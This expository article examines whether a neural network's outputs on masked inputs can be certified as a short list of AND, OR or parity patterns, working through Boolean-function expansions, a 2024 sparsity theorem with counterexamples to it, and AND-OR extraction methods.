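# When a Neural Network's Behaviour on Masked Inputs Can Be Certified as a Short List of Patterns

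## Masked inputs, patterns of visible parts, and what a certificate says

Removal-based explanation methods find which parts of an input a machine-learning model depends on. They hide some of the input, such as a few words of a sentence or some patches of an image, then run the model again and record how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) fits 26 existing methods into this scheme and distinguishes them by how they remove parts, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise each part's influence.

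Many of these methods give each part of the input a single number. These numbers can't capture how words combine in a sentence like "Her acting never fails to impress", where "never" and "fails" each sound negative but together express praise. A newer line of research instead lists patterns of parts that occur together and how much each pattern adds to or subtracts from the score. Some of the researchers hold that, for a given input, a short list of patterns accounts for every change that masking can produce.

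Such a list would be useful to someone who has to audit an automated decision, because they can read fifty patterns but not the billions of numbers inside a network. But they can rely on the list only to the extent that there is evidence it matches the model, and "matches" could mean several different things. Mathematicians have worked on a closely related problem for decades in the analysis of Boolean functions, which are functions of many on/off switches. Their theorems state precisely when something short can replace such a function, so they are a good standard for judging the claims about networks.

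### The masked function

An input divided into n parts has a masked function f, which takes a set S of those parts and returns the model's output when only the parts in S are visible. Each input has its own masked function, even under the same model.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the six-word sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as their running example. Their sentiment experiments use DistilBERT, a small language model further trained to label reviews as positive or negative. To find f(S), they replace every word outside S with the vocabulary's placeholder token for unknown words, run the model, and record the logit of the positive class, the raw score before conversion into a probability. Six words allow 2^6 = 64 sets, so 64 runs of the model fill in the whole table of f. Hiding only "never" turns the score negative. For a similar classifier, Kang, Erginbas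 and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, report +0.98 for the full sentence and −0.96 with "never" hidden.

The way to mask an input and score the output depends on the type of input and model. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) mask a word in a large language model's input by overwriting the word's internal vector with a fixed baseline vector, and they track the log-odds of one particular next token. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues mask parts of a photograph by blurring squares of a 6-by-8 grid. For a model that writes free text, they score how probable the original answer remains under each mask.

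None of these conventions is the right one, and each yields a different f. A sentence in which every second word is a placeholder is also probably unlike most of the classifier's training data. The masked function describes the model's behaviour only on such masked texts, so it doesn't show what happens when a writer replaces "never" with "rarely".

### Two ways to write it as a sum

An AND term is a pattern that contributes a fixed amount to the output when every part in a set T is visible, and nothing otherwise. The amount, I(T), is the AND coefficient. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend and mathematicians the Möbius coefficient, and both names turn up in papers on neural networks. The AND expansion adds up the terms that a mask switches on:

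f(S) = Σ I(T), over all sets T inside S.

The inversion formula recovers the coefficients from the outputs. With |S| for the number of parts in S, it reads

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) f(T), over all sets T inside S.

The alternating signs subtract whatever the smaller sets already explain, so I(S) is what remains when the parts of S appear together.

A parity term works differently. It is +1 when an even number of the parts in a set T are visible and −1 when an odd number are. Writing S∩T for the visible parts of T, its value under mask S is (−1)^|S∩T|. Sums of parity terms give the Fourier expansion:

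f(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S∩T|, over all 2^n sets T,

and its inversion formula is an average over all masks:

F(T) = (1/2^n) · Σ f(S) · (−1)^|S∩T|, over all 2^n sets S.

An input of just two words, "never" and "fails", illustrates both. With the figures from the film review rounded, the output is 0 when both words are hidden, −1 when only one is visible, and +1 when both are visible.

| Set of words | Output with only these visible | AND coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
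|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| never | −1 | −1 | −1/4 |
| fails | −1 | −1 | −1/4 |
| never, fails | +1 | 3 | 3/4 |

The AND coefficient of "never" is −1 − 0 = −1, and the coefficient of "fails" is the same. For the pair, the formula gives 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 0 = 3. The two words' separate effects add up to −2, and the pair's coefficient raises the total to +1, which is the sentence's score.

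Multiplying each output by a set's parity term and averaging the results gives that set's Fourier coefficient. The parity term for the empty set is always +1, so the empty set's coefficient is the mean output, (0 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = −1/4. For "never", the signs flip wherever "never" is visible, so the coefficient is (0 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −1/4. The coefficient for "fails" is the same by symmetry. For the pair, the signs flip where exactly one word is visible, so the coefficient is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4.

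The square of a Fourier coefficient is its Fourier weight. The weights here are 1/16, 1/16, 1/16 and 9/16, which sum to 3/4. The mean squared output is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, also 3/4. The two are equal by Parseval's identity, which holds for every function when the average runs over all masks equally. The squares of the AND coefficients need not sum to the mean squared output, and here they sum to 11.

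### Exact for every function

Both expansions reproduce f exactly, but we can't infer much about f from this, because it would be true even if the outputs were random. Rothvoss (2025), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, states that every real-valued function of n switches has exactly one expansion of each kind. The table of f has 2^n outputs and each expansion has 2^n coefficients, so each expansion contains the same information as the table in a different form.

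Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, prove that the AND expansion with all 2^n terms matches a network's output on every masked input. They present this as a guarantee of faithfulness, which it is, but it holds for any function, so it cannot be evidence that the network is simple inside. The full set of terms also still matches perfectly when they adjust the baseline values that stand in for hidden parts to shorten the list, even though the coefficients change.

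A match from few terms would be informative. That such a match exists is an empirical claim about particular networks and inputs, though Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) also prove it under certain conditions in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. With no restriction on the coefficients, the fit is perfect, but Kang and colleagues rightly judge in *Learning to Understand* that it fails their test of simplicity. On three tasks with about 20 parts each, they found that a few thousand AND terms brought the fit close to perfect. That is a large reduction from roughly a million possible terms, but it is still not a short list.

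Any list shorter than 2^n is a surrogate, a short formula that stands in for the masked function, and the two expansions behave very differently when shortened. In the two-word example, keeping only the constant and the pair term of the parity expansion gives a surrogate equal to −1/4 plus or minus 3/4. Its mean squared error is exactly the weight of the two dropped terms, 1/8. Its R², a common measure of fit equal to 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the output, is 0.82.

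Doing the same with AND terms gives a surrogate with outputs 0, 0, 0 and 3. Its mean squared error is 1.5 and its R² is about −1.2, so a constant guess would do better. Refitting the remaining coefficients, to a constant of −2/3 and a pair term of 5/3, raises R² to 0.76. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues refit in this way by regression. However, the refitted numbers are no longer the model's AND coefficients. The pair's coefficient in the model is 3, not 5/3.

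### Degree, weight and influence

The degree of f is the number of parts in the largest set with a non-zero coefficient. Rothvoss shows that it is the same in both expansions. For the two words, the degree is 2.

Exact degree is sensitive to small changes, since one tiny coefficient on a large set can raise it to n. Tail weight, the total Fourier weight on terms of degree k or more, is less affected by small coefficients. A function with little tail weight is spectrally concentrated. In the example, the tail weight from degree 2 upwards is 9/16, three quarters of the total, so most of the weight is on the pair rather than on single words.

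The influence of part i is the total Fourier weight of the terms that contain i. For "never", this is 1/16 + 9/16 = 5/8. For a yes/no decision with outputs +1 and −1, the influence equals the fraction of masks on which toggling part i flips the decision, which is how *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) defines it.

To see this, we turn the score into a decision that is "positive" (+1) if the score is above zero and "not positive" (−1) otherwise. The outputs become −1, −1, −1, +1, and the Fourier coefficients become −1/2, −1/2, −1/2, +1/2. The influence of "never" is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. This is correct because toggling "never" changes the decision exactly when "fails" is visible, which happens on half of the masks. The total influence, or average sensitivity, is the sum of the influences of all parts. It is 1 for this decision and 5/4 for the original score. It also equals the sum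 of each term's weight times the number of parts in the term, so a low total influence limits how much weight large sets can have.

All these weights depend on a mask distribution, the rule for drawing random masks. "Uniform" masks keep each part with probability 1/2, so every set S is equally likely. A "p-biased" distribution keeps each part with probability p. With p = 0.9, toggling "never" flips the decision nine times in ten instead of half the time, and the mean squared score is 0.99, but the squares of the plain parity coefficients still sum to 0.75. Rescaling the parity terms for each p restores Parseval's identity. AND coefficients and degree need no adjustment because they depend only on the table of f, not on how often each row comes up.

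### Few parts, few terms, short terms, low degree

People who call a function simple may have any of four properties in mind.

The function may depend on only a few of its n parts. If it depends on at most k of them, it is called a k-junta. The function may also have low degree, or few terms in one of its expansions. Or it may have small width, which is the number of parts in the longest conjunction on a list of patterns.

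Width usually comes up with yes/no decisions, where the list has a different form. It is an OR of conjunctions, so the answer is yes if at least one of them holds. Logicians call this a DNF, for disjunctive normal form. *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas* (2020) gives the standard definitions, in which size is the number of conjunctions and width is the length of the longest. A conjunction there may also require some part to be absent. *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation* (2026) works with monotone DNFs, whose conjunctions only require parts to be present.

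With 20 parts the four properties already come apart:

| Function of 20 parts | Parts it depends on | AND terms | Parity terms | Degree | Longest conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 for each visible part | 20 | 20 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if all 20 parts are visible, else 0 | 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 if at least one of ten separate pairs is fully visible, else 0 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 2, as an OR |
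| Any decision that depends on the same three parts | at most 3 | at most 8 | at most 8 | at most 3 | at most 3 |

The ten pairs can be written as an OR with ten entries of two words each, which anyone could read, but writing them as a sum of AND terms takes 1,023 entries. The sum needs an entry for each pair and a correction for every combination of pairs. Two visible pairs would otherwise count twice, so they need a correction of −1, and three need a further correction. So "a short list of patterns" is ambiguous unless we say whether the patterns add or whether any one of them suffices.

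Whether a function has a short list of terms also depends on the expansion. A single AND over 20 parts expands into about a million parity terms of equal size. A single parity over 20 parts expands into about a million AND terms, so parity is a standard example of a function with no short AND list. Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases*, design algorithms for several other expansions, each with its own notion of sparsity.

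Dependence on few parts is the strongest of the four properties because it bounds the other three. But for a function that depends on k parts, the bound on the number of terms is 2^k, which is 8 for three parts and about a million for twenty. A function that depends on only twenty parts of a thousand-word document may therefore still have no list short enough for a person to read.

A DNF with few terms can be approximated by one with short terms. *Sharper bounds on the Fourier concentration of DNFs* (2021) records that dropping the long conjunctions from a DNF of size s leaves one of width log(s/ε) that disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of masks. Under uniform masks, a conjunction of w parts is fully visible with probability 2^−w, so a long one almost never affects the output. With 500 conjunctions and an allowed disagreement of 1%, every conjunction with 16 or more parts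 can be dropped. Short terms do not guarantee few terms, since a DNF of width 2 on a thousand parts can contain 499,500 different pairs.

The argument also depends on uniform masks. If each part stays visible with probability 0.9, a conjunction of 16 parts holds on about 19% of masks, and dropping it may cause a significant error.

### What a certificate has to state

A certificate is a claim that specifies its error, confidence and mask distribution, and that follows from a theorem or from counted model calls. We can get the simplest kind without any theory of neural networks, by comparing a surrogate for a yes/no decision with the model on 299 fresh uniform masks. If the two agree on every mask, we have 95% confidence that they disagree on at most 1% of uniform masks, because a surrogate with a higher error rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

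It is easy to read too much into even this small certificate, usually because of the masks. Uniform masks hide about half of the input. With 20 parts, only 211 of the 1,048,576 masks hide two parts or fewer, and those look most like the real input. A surrogate could be wrong on all 211 and still be well within its 1% error limit. The 299 test masks would also miss all 211 about 94% of the time.

In the ten-pairs example, the distribution over masks determines which constant answer is a good surrogate. Under uniform masks, at least one pair is almost always visible, so the constant answer "yes" is wrong on only 5.6% of masks. If each part is instead kept with probability 0.1, the constant answer "no" is wrong on only 9.6%. A claim about all masks would rule out both constants, but a claim about "most masks" has no definite meaning until the distribution is specified.

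For decisions, it is natural to measure a surrogate's error by counting disagreements. For scores, researchers mostly report R², an average. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues measure it on 10,000 random masks per input. A high R² can hide a cluster of failures. If a decision splits evenly between +1 and −1, a surrogate that gets all 211 nearly complete inputs wrong and everything else right has an R² above 0.999. Lou and colleagues aim for an error below a small bound on every one of the 2^n masks, which would rule out such a cluster if the bound is shown to hold for every mask and not only on average.

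It also matters whether the claim concerns a decision or the score behind it. The score for "never" and "fails" needed three AND terms. Its thresholded version needs only a constant of −1 and a pair term of 2, with no separate effects for the two words. A list for the decision may be enough for an auditor who wants to know why an applicant was refused, but finding out how close the case was requires the score.

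Every example so far has concerned one input. Ren and colleagues, in their paper on sparse concepts, point out that different inputs trigger different patterns in the same network, so a list that fits one application letter is not guaranteed to fit the next. A claim about letters in general requires either a sample of letters as well as masks or a theorem that covers them all.

The full table takes 2^n model calls, which is 64 for the film review and about a million for an input with 20 parts. For an 8,000-word prompt, Kang and colleagues rightly say in *Learning to Understand* that making that many calls is nowhere near possible. Estimating a single Fourier coefficient can take far fewer calls, because the coefficient is an average and can be estimated from random masks. If the output stays between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that 2,952 uniformly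 random masks are enough to estimate the coefficient to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whether the input has 20 parts or 20,000.

Computing the AND coefficient for a set of k parts takes 2^k model calls, and the result is exact if the model's output has no noise. If the output is noisy, the errors add up across the alternating sum, so a coefficient for five parts, which combines 32 outputs, has about 32 times the variance of a single output. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues give this as the reason for searching among parity terms first and converting to AND terms afterwards. With or without noise, finding the few large coefficients among 2^n candidates is harder than computing one that has already been chosen.

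## The 2024 theorem that trained networks use few AND terms

A list that fits one input may not fit the next, so an auditor would like a theorem that covers all well-trained networks. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University set out to prove one. Ren and colleagues published the result at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives in DNNs* (deep neural networks). The paper assumes three conditions, none of which involves the network's architecture, and derives from them a limit on how many AND terms can be large.

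### Short lists before the proof

The group had been finding short lists for some time before it could explain them. In a 2021 paper on sparse concepts, Jie Ren and colleagues (Qihan Ren led the theorem paper) trained networks on film reviews, handwritten digits, photographs of faces, and tables of census and bike-rental data. For most of the networks, 10 to 100 AND terms were enough to approximate the outputs. On television-news data, networks trained to withstand adversarial inputs, which are small changes designed to cause mistakes, needed fewer terms than ordinary ones.

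Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, repeated the count on more datasets. They called a term salient if its coefficient exceeded 5% of the largest one, and found about 20 to 80 salient terms per input. The inputs had few parts. For example, they merged the 2,500 points in a 3D scan of a motorbike into eight to ten parts, such as the seat and the front wheel, which allowed at most 1,024 terms.

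Li and Zhang also worried that the coefficients might be a meaningless mathematical by-product, so they compared pairs of networks trained separately on the same task. Between 50% and 95% of one network's salient terms were also salient in the other, compared with less than 5% for random sets. Networks trained on wrong labels or noisy inputs did worse on a related test because their salient terms varied much more between inputs. They did not prove that shared patterns must emerge, and acknowledged that there might be no such proof.

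*Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled* (2023) extended the experiments to a large language model, where longer lists usually matched the outputs more closely.

### Three assumptions about masked inputs

The theorem concerns the gain u(S) = f(S) − f(∅), which is how much the output rises above its value when every part is hidden. The output here is the log-odds of the correct answer. Write ū(m) for the average gain over all masks that leave exactly m parts visible. Ren and colleagues assume that:

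- no AND term has more than M parts, for some M smaller than n;
- ū(m) never falls as m rises;
- ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m, for some positive constant p.

The constant p limits how quickly the model's confidence can fall as parts are hidden. With p = 1, hiding half of the visible parts leaves at least half of the average gain, and with p = 1.5 it leaves at least 35%.

The paper gives a plausible reason for each assumption. A term with 100 parts would vanish if any one of them were hidden, and a pattern that delicate is usually a sign of overfitting. Classifiers must often handle partly hidden objects, so a well-trained classifier's confidence should rise on average as more of the object is visible, and should not collapse when slightly less is.

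The last two assumptions concern only averages, so a single word can lower the score. But the two-word example from the film review violates the second one, because its average gain is 0 with nothing visible, −1 with one word visible and +1 with both. Ren and colleagues expect such reversals to average out over the many masks of a longer input.

### From average gains to a number of terms

The proof begins with a formula that connects the averages to the coefficients. Let A(k) be the sum of the coefficients of all k-part terms, with their signs. A given set of k parts lies inside a random m-part mask with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of n. Therefore

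ū(m) = Σ [C(m,k)/C(n,k)] · A(k), over k from 1 to M.

For "never" and "fails", A(1) = −2 and A(2) = 3. The formula gives ū(1) = ½ · (−2) = −1 and ū(2) = −2 + 3 = 1, as it should.

Setting m′ = 1 in the third assumption gives ū(m) ≤ m^p · ū(1), and the second assumption gives ū(m) ≥ 0. So for every m from M to n, a certain weighted sum of the totals A(k) lies between 0 and m^p · ū(1). From this, the paper's Theorem 2 derives an expression for each A(k) separately, as ū(1) multiplied by a sum of powers of n whose leading power is at most n^(p+δ). Any number can be written in powers of n, so how much the theorem restricts A(k) depends on the size of the correction δ. The upper limit on δ depends on how the totals for different k combine, and it can be large if they nearly cancel.

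Theorem 3 goes from totals to a count, and for this it needs the cancellation ratio

η(k) = A(k) / Σ |I(T)|, over all k-part sets T.

The ratio is 1 if all the k-part coefficients are positive, −1 if all are negative, and close to 0 if the positive and negative ones nearly cancel. Now suppose that R(k) of the k-part terms have a coefficient of size τ or more. Their absolute sizes add up to at least τ · R(k), and all the absolute sizes at that k add up to |A(k)|/|η(k)|. It follows that

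R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|).

Combining the two theorems gives a limit of roughly n^(p+δ)/(τ|η(k)|). If p + δ is around 2 and the ratio |η(k)| isn't tiny, the limit grows roughly as the square of the input's length, while the number of possible terms grows exponentially. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is much weaker when positive and negative terms almost cancel.

### A thousand sentences

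The experiments tested the assumptions and the bound on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The models were OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, three language models from 2022 and 2023 with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Each sentence stopped just before a meaningful word that the model had to predict. Ten of the words before it were the parts that could be masked, and the rest stayed visible. Ten parts allow 1,024 masks, so the full tables required about a million calls per model.

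The threshold τ was again 5% of the largest coefficient, and M was 9.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences where the average gain never falls | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Salient terms in those sentences, on average | 29.1 | 50.7 | 30.2 |
| Salient terms in the other sentences, on average | 42.7 | 79.7 | 65.9 |
| Salient terms with at most nine words, on average | 28.7 | 50.5 | 30.1 |
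| Upper bound from the theorem, on average | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |

The values of p were also moderate, around 0.9 to 1.5, so the assumptions about averages fit most of these sentences well. Only 3% to 5% of the possible terms are salient in them.

The sentences that break the second assumption have more salient terms, about twice as many for Aquila-7B, but still only 4% to 8% of the 1,024. The theorem doesn't apply to these sentences, so something other than its conditions must be keeping their lists fairly short.

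The number of salient terms also varies widely between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation is 52, nearly twice the mean of 29, so some sentences must have far more than 29.

The evidence supports the assumption about large terms less well. Raising the limit from nine words to ten adds an average of 0.33 salient terms per sentence for OPT-1.3B, 0.18 for LLaMA-7B and 0.03 for Aquila-7B. An input with ten parts has only one ten-part term. If the averages for the two limits cover the same sentences, that term was salient in about a third of the sentences for OPT-1.3B, and M = 9 is wrong for those sentences.

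Two choices probably helped to keep the lists short. Ren and colleagues discarded sentences for which the model predicted a word like "the", or for which the full sentence raised the log-odds by less than a set amount. They also adjusted the outputs before counting. An optimiser could move each of the 1,024 outputs by up to 4% of the full sentence's gain, and it minimised the total size of the coefficients, which favours short lists. The adjustments were meant to remove noise, but a five-word coefficient combines 32 outputs, so they can shift it by as much as 1.28 times the full gain. The counts therefore describe a slightly edited version of each model.

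A count of salient terms also doesn't measure fit. The reported bounds imply that the absolute values of all the coefficients add up to 9 to 15 times the largest one, and the salient terms account for at least 2 to 3 times that coefficient. If the terms below the threshold all had the same sign, they could add up to at most about 7 to 11 times the largest coefficient on a single mask. They probably don't all have the same sign, but neither the theorem nor the count rules it out.

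### Same averages, many more terms

The averages determine nothing about the coefficients except the totals A(k), so we can add any set of coefficients that sums to zero at each k without changing any ū(m).

Suppose an input has ten parts and a function adds 1 for each visible part. The function has ten AND terms, and ū(m) = m. Now suppose we add a term for each set of two to nine parts, with a coefficient of +0.1 for half the sets of each size and −0.1 for the other half. There are 45 sets of two parts and 45 of eight, so we leave out one set of each of these sizes so that the halves are equal. This adds 1,010 terms.

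All three assumptions still hold, with M = 9 and p = 1, and the average gain is still exactly m. But 1,020 of the 1,024 possible terms have non-zero coefficients, and all of these coefficients exceed 5% of the largest, so all 1,020 terms are salient by the paper's definition.

This function's outputs don't vary wildly. If the signs are assigned at random, the output for a mask with five visible parts typically differs from the average of 5 by about 0.5. With nine visible parts, the typical difference is about 1.5. Ren and colleagues remark that their proof doesn't use the spread of outputs around each average, which is why it can't detect the extra terms. The original ten terms still explain most of the variation in the new function, so a function can have a thousand salient terms and still have a decent short surrogate.

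For the added terms, A(k) and η(k) are both zero, so the bound in Theorem 3 is zero divided by zero. We can recover a meaningful version by noticing that |A(k)|/|η(k)| is, by definition, just the sum of the absolute coefficients. The bound then reads

R(k) ≤ Σ |I(T)| / τ.

This is true of any function, whether or not it meets the three assumptions, because a fixed total can contain only so many pieces of size τ. For the example above, it gives a limit of 2,220 salient terms, more than double the number that exist.

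Computing the exact cancellation ratio requires every k-part coefficient, and once we have them all, we can count the large ones directly. In the SQuAD experiment, the bounds were about six to seven times higher than that count. We could estimate the ratio from a random sample of k-part sets, at 2^k model calls each, but if the function is sparse, a small sample will probably miss the few large coefficients that matter most.

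Ren and colleagues point out that the assumptions about averages take little compute to check. With t random masks at each of the n sizes, the check takes about n · t model calls instead of 2^n. They also write that their theory guarantees sparsity "without a need of actually computing the interactions". The balanced example shows that this is wrong, because it would pass the check perfectly without being sparse.

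The count can also grow when terms of different sizes cancel each other. Consider an input with ten parts and a function that equals 1 if at least one of nine of them is visible and 0 otherwise. Its AND expansion has 511 terms. The coefficients are +1 for sets with an odd number of parts and −1 for sets with an even number, so η(k) is always 1 or −1 and nothing cancels at any given k. The average gain is 0.9 with one part visible and 1 with two or more, which comfortably satisfies the second and third assumptions. The largest term has nine parts, which M = 9 permits. The coefficients for successive sizes total 9, −36, 84, −126, 126 and so on, and the cancellation between these totals enters the theorem through δ.

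### Exceptions and replies

Ren and colleagues list several situations in which the AND terms are not sparse. Random noise in the outputs leaves almost no coefficient near zero. Periodic outputs, such as the sine of a sum, also produce long lists, as do parity rules and ORs over many parts, such as a sky detector that responds to any one of many blue patches.

The paper illustrates the parity case with a small network trained to judge whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones. The network was right on all 1,000 training strings, and p was between 9.9 and 19.7. With p = 9.9, the third assumption allows the average gain to fall by 99.9% when half of the visible parts are hidden, so it requires almost nothing.

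They reply that ordinary tasks avoid these cases. Small noise can be estimated and subtracted. They do not regard parity as a typical classification task, because it contains no patterns to recognise. A large OR can be treated as a single concept and removed before counting, as the group's later lists do by adding OR terms. They also say they aimed to identify conditions for sparsity, not to guarantee it in every network.

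The reply is reasonable for parity, which few people would train a commercial model to compute, but it is weaker for ORs. A system that refuses a loan if it finds any one of nine red flags is computing an OR, and an auditor could easily encounter such a system. Ren and colleagues argue that large ORs fall outside the theorem because they break the limit on the size of terms. An OR over all ten words of an input does break that limit, but an OR over nine of them satisfies every assumption used in their experiment and still has 511 terms.

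Other simple functions also have long AND lists. Katar (2026), in *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions*, considers functions in which each visible part multiplies the output by its own factor. With ten parts, ten factors describe such a function completely, but all 1,023 of its AND coefficients for non-empty sets can be non-zero. Threshold rules, which respond once enough parts are visible, can also have mostly non-zero coefficients. A long AND list may therefore mean only that AND terms are a poor way to describe what the model does.

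### What the theorem does establish

The formula for ū(m) is correct, and it is useful because it gives the signed total of the coefficients at each k from a few averages that take little compute to estimate. If M is fixed and n is very large, the assumptions also keep each total below a constant multiple of n^p · ū(1). But the constant grows quickly with M, so the bound is no help when M = 9 and n = 10.

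When M is small, the limit on the size of terms alone reduces the number of possible terms. With M = 3, an input with ten parts has at most 175 non-empty terms, whatever the averages are. With M = 9, the limit rules out only one of that input's 1,024 possible terms. For an input with a thousand parts, even M = 3 allows about 167 million terms.

The count also needs no further measurement if all the coefficients are positive or zero. They then add up to the full gain u(N), where N is the set of all parts, so at most 20 of them can reach 5% of that gain, however long the input is. Networks don't have to meet this condition, and ordinary language often doesn't, as in "never fails". But the closer a model comes to meeting it, the more we can learn from the averages about the length of the list.

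So the theorem is best read as conditional. If the totals are small and the terms of each size mostly have the same sign, few terms can be large. For the three language models, the evidence that the lists are short comes from the full tables, which cover ten words at a time. The theorem does not extend this result to longer inputs unless someone knows the cancellation ratio for those inputs.

### Later versions

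Several later papers present the result as stronger than it is. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restates it as a limit of order n^ξ/τ, with ξ usually between 1.9 and 2.2, but omits the cancellation ratio, without which the claim is false. One counterexample is a function on an input with 100 parts that adds 1 for each visible part and gives every five-part set a coefficient of +1 or −1, in equal numbers. It meets the conditions with M = 5 and p = 1 but has about 75 million terms of magnitude 1, whereas 100^2.2 is about 25,000.

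The same paper reports that an untrained network with random parameters has most of its coefficient strength in medium-sized terms. Training first weakens the medium and large terms and strengthens the small ones. Larger terms return later, around the time the network begins to overfit. Because a network can acquire a short list during training and then partly lose it, an auditor would have reason to repeat the measurement after a model is retrained.

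Papers still built on the theorem in 2026. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) relies on it to conclude that a small number of terms can estimate the output on all 2^n masks. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes the three assumptions as sufficient conditions for sparsity but then checks the sparsity empirically, which is safer. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) reports such a check on 100 inputs, each of which typically had no more than about 50 salient AND and OR terms.

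*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) is the same group's more careful refinement of the theorem. It drops the limit on the size of terms. It still requires the average output to rise with the number of visible parts, and adds that the rate of increase must change only gradually. Under these conditions, the number of salient terms is at most B/(ηε). Here ε is both the threshold for a salient term and the permitted error on each mask, and B is the smallest sum of absolute totals that fits the averages to within ε. The ratio η is now a single number for the whole list, which includes OR terms.

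They state that they measure η and do not derive it from theory. For language models, the mean is 0.376 and the ratio is above 0.1 in more than 96.6% of samples. For image networks, the mean is 0.247 and the ratio is above 0.1 in 86.9% of samples. They estimate B from 10,000 randomly drawn curves of averages for each setting and report the 95th percentile, so the result describes most curves that meet the criteria, not the worst one.

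The limit on the number of terms depends heavily on η. Suppose that the average output rises in a straight line and that ε is 2% of the full gain, which is close to the paper's setting. B is then about equal to the full gain, and the limit is roughly 50/η. This gives 133 terms at the mean ratio for language models and 500 at a ratio of 0.1, out of 2,048 candidates for an input with ten parts. The balanced example has a ratio of about 0.05 if we enlarge its added coefficients to 0.2 so that they all reach this threshold. Most of the measured samples have clearly higher ratios, which is evidence that cancellation is limited in the tested models, though it again comes from complete tables of outputs.

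Zhang and colleagues count an average of 10.2 to 79.1 salient terms per input across their models, which include language models of up to 14 billion parameters. The counts do not rise noticeably with model size.

Independent measurements also suggest that small terms account for most, but not all, of the variance in a model's output. Katar computed exact output tables for six language models on 24 sentiment sentences of twelve words each. Interactions among three or more words accounted for 14% to 27% of the variance, so a list limited to single words and pairs would miss that share.

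## Lists of AND and OR patterns extracted from language models

The latest counts from Zhang's group include OR terms as well as AND terms. An OR term contributes a fixed amount when at least one part in a set is visible, and nothing when all of them are hidden. The group added these terms because inputs often contain redundant evidence. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a film review with the words "boring and disappointing", where either word is enough to make the review negative.

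AND terms are a clumsy way to describe this. Let a, b and c equal 1 when three words are visible and 0 when they are hidden, so that the product ab is the AND of the first two. Then

(a or b or c) = a + b + c − ab − ac − bc + abc.

With two words visible, the right-hand side is 2 − 1 = 1, and with all three visible it is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Replacing one OR term over m parts requires an AND term for every non-empty set of those parts. That is 2^m − 1 terms, or seven for three parts and 1,023 for ten.

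A list with only OR terms has the opposite problem, because an AND over m parts takes 2^m − 1 OR terms. For two words, ab = a + b − (a or b). Li and Zhang therefore use both AND and OR terms in one list.

### How the extraction works

The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on all 2^n masks and record f(S) for each.
2. Pick a free number γ(S) for every mask and split the output into an AND half, ½f(S) + γ(S), and an OR half, ½f(S) − γ(S).
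3. Compute AND coefficients I(S) from the AND half with the usual inversion formula. Compute OR coefficients J(S) from the OR half with a mirror-image formula, J(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · f_or(N∖T), over all sets T inside S. Here f_or is the OR half and N∖T is the mask that hides exactly the parts in T.
4. Adjust all the γ values to make the summed size of the coefficients, Σ|I(S)| + Σ|J(S)|, as small as possible.
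5. Keep the coefficients above a cut-off and drop the rest.

Step 4 minimises total size because searching directly for the fewest terms is much harder.

The two-word example from the film review shows what the split can do. Its AND coefficients are −1, −1 and 3, with a total size of 5. The best choice of γ is:

| Visible words | Output | γ | AND half | OR half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
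| never | −1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| fails | −1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| never, fails | +1 | 3/2 | 2 | −1 |

The list now has two terms with a total size of 3. One lowers the score by 1 when at least one of the words is visible, and the other raises it by 2 when both are. This list arguably describes the sentence better than the three AND terms do.

### Exact for any γ

The complete list reproduces f on every mask, whatever γ is. The AND expansion can match any function exactly, so it matches the AND half of f. The OR expansion is the AND expansion with "visible" and "hidden" swapped, so it can also match any function, including the OR half. The two halves add up to f because γ cancels. Even random values of γ would give a perfect match, although the list would be very long.

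The split is therefore a choice of description. It has 2^n free numbers, as many as the table has outputs, and the model's behaviour under masking doesn't determine any of them. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, acknowledge that the match holds even if the optimiser doesn't find the best γ, and that the match alone doesn't make the patterns faithful.

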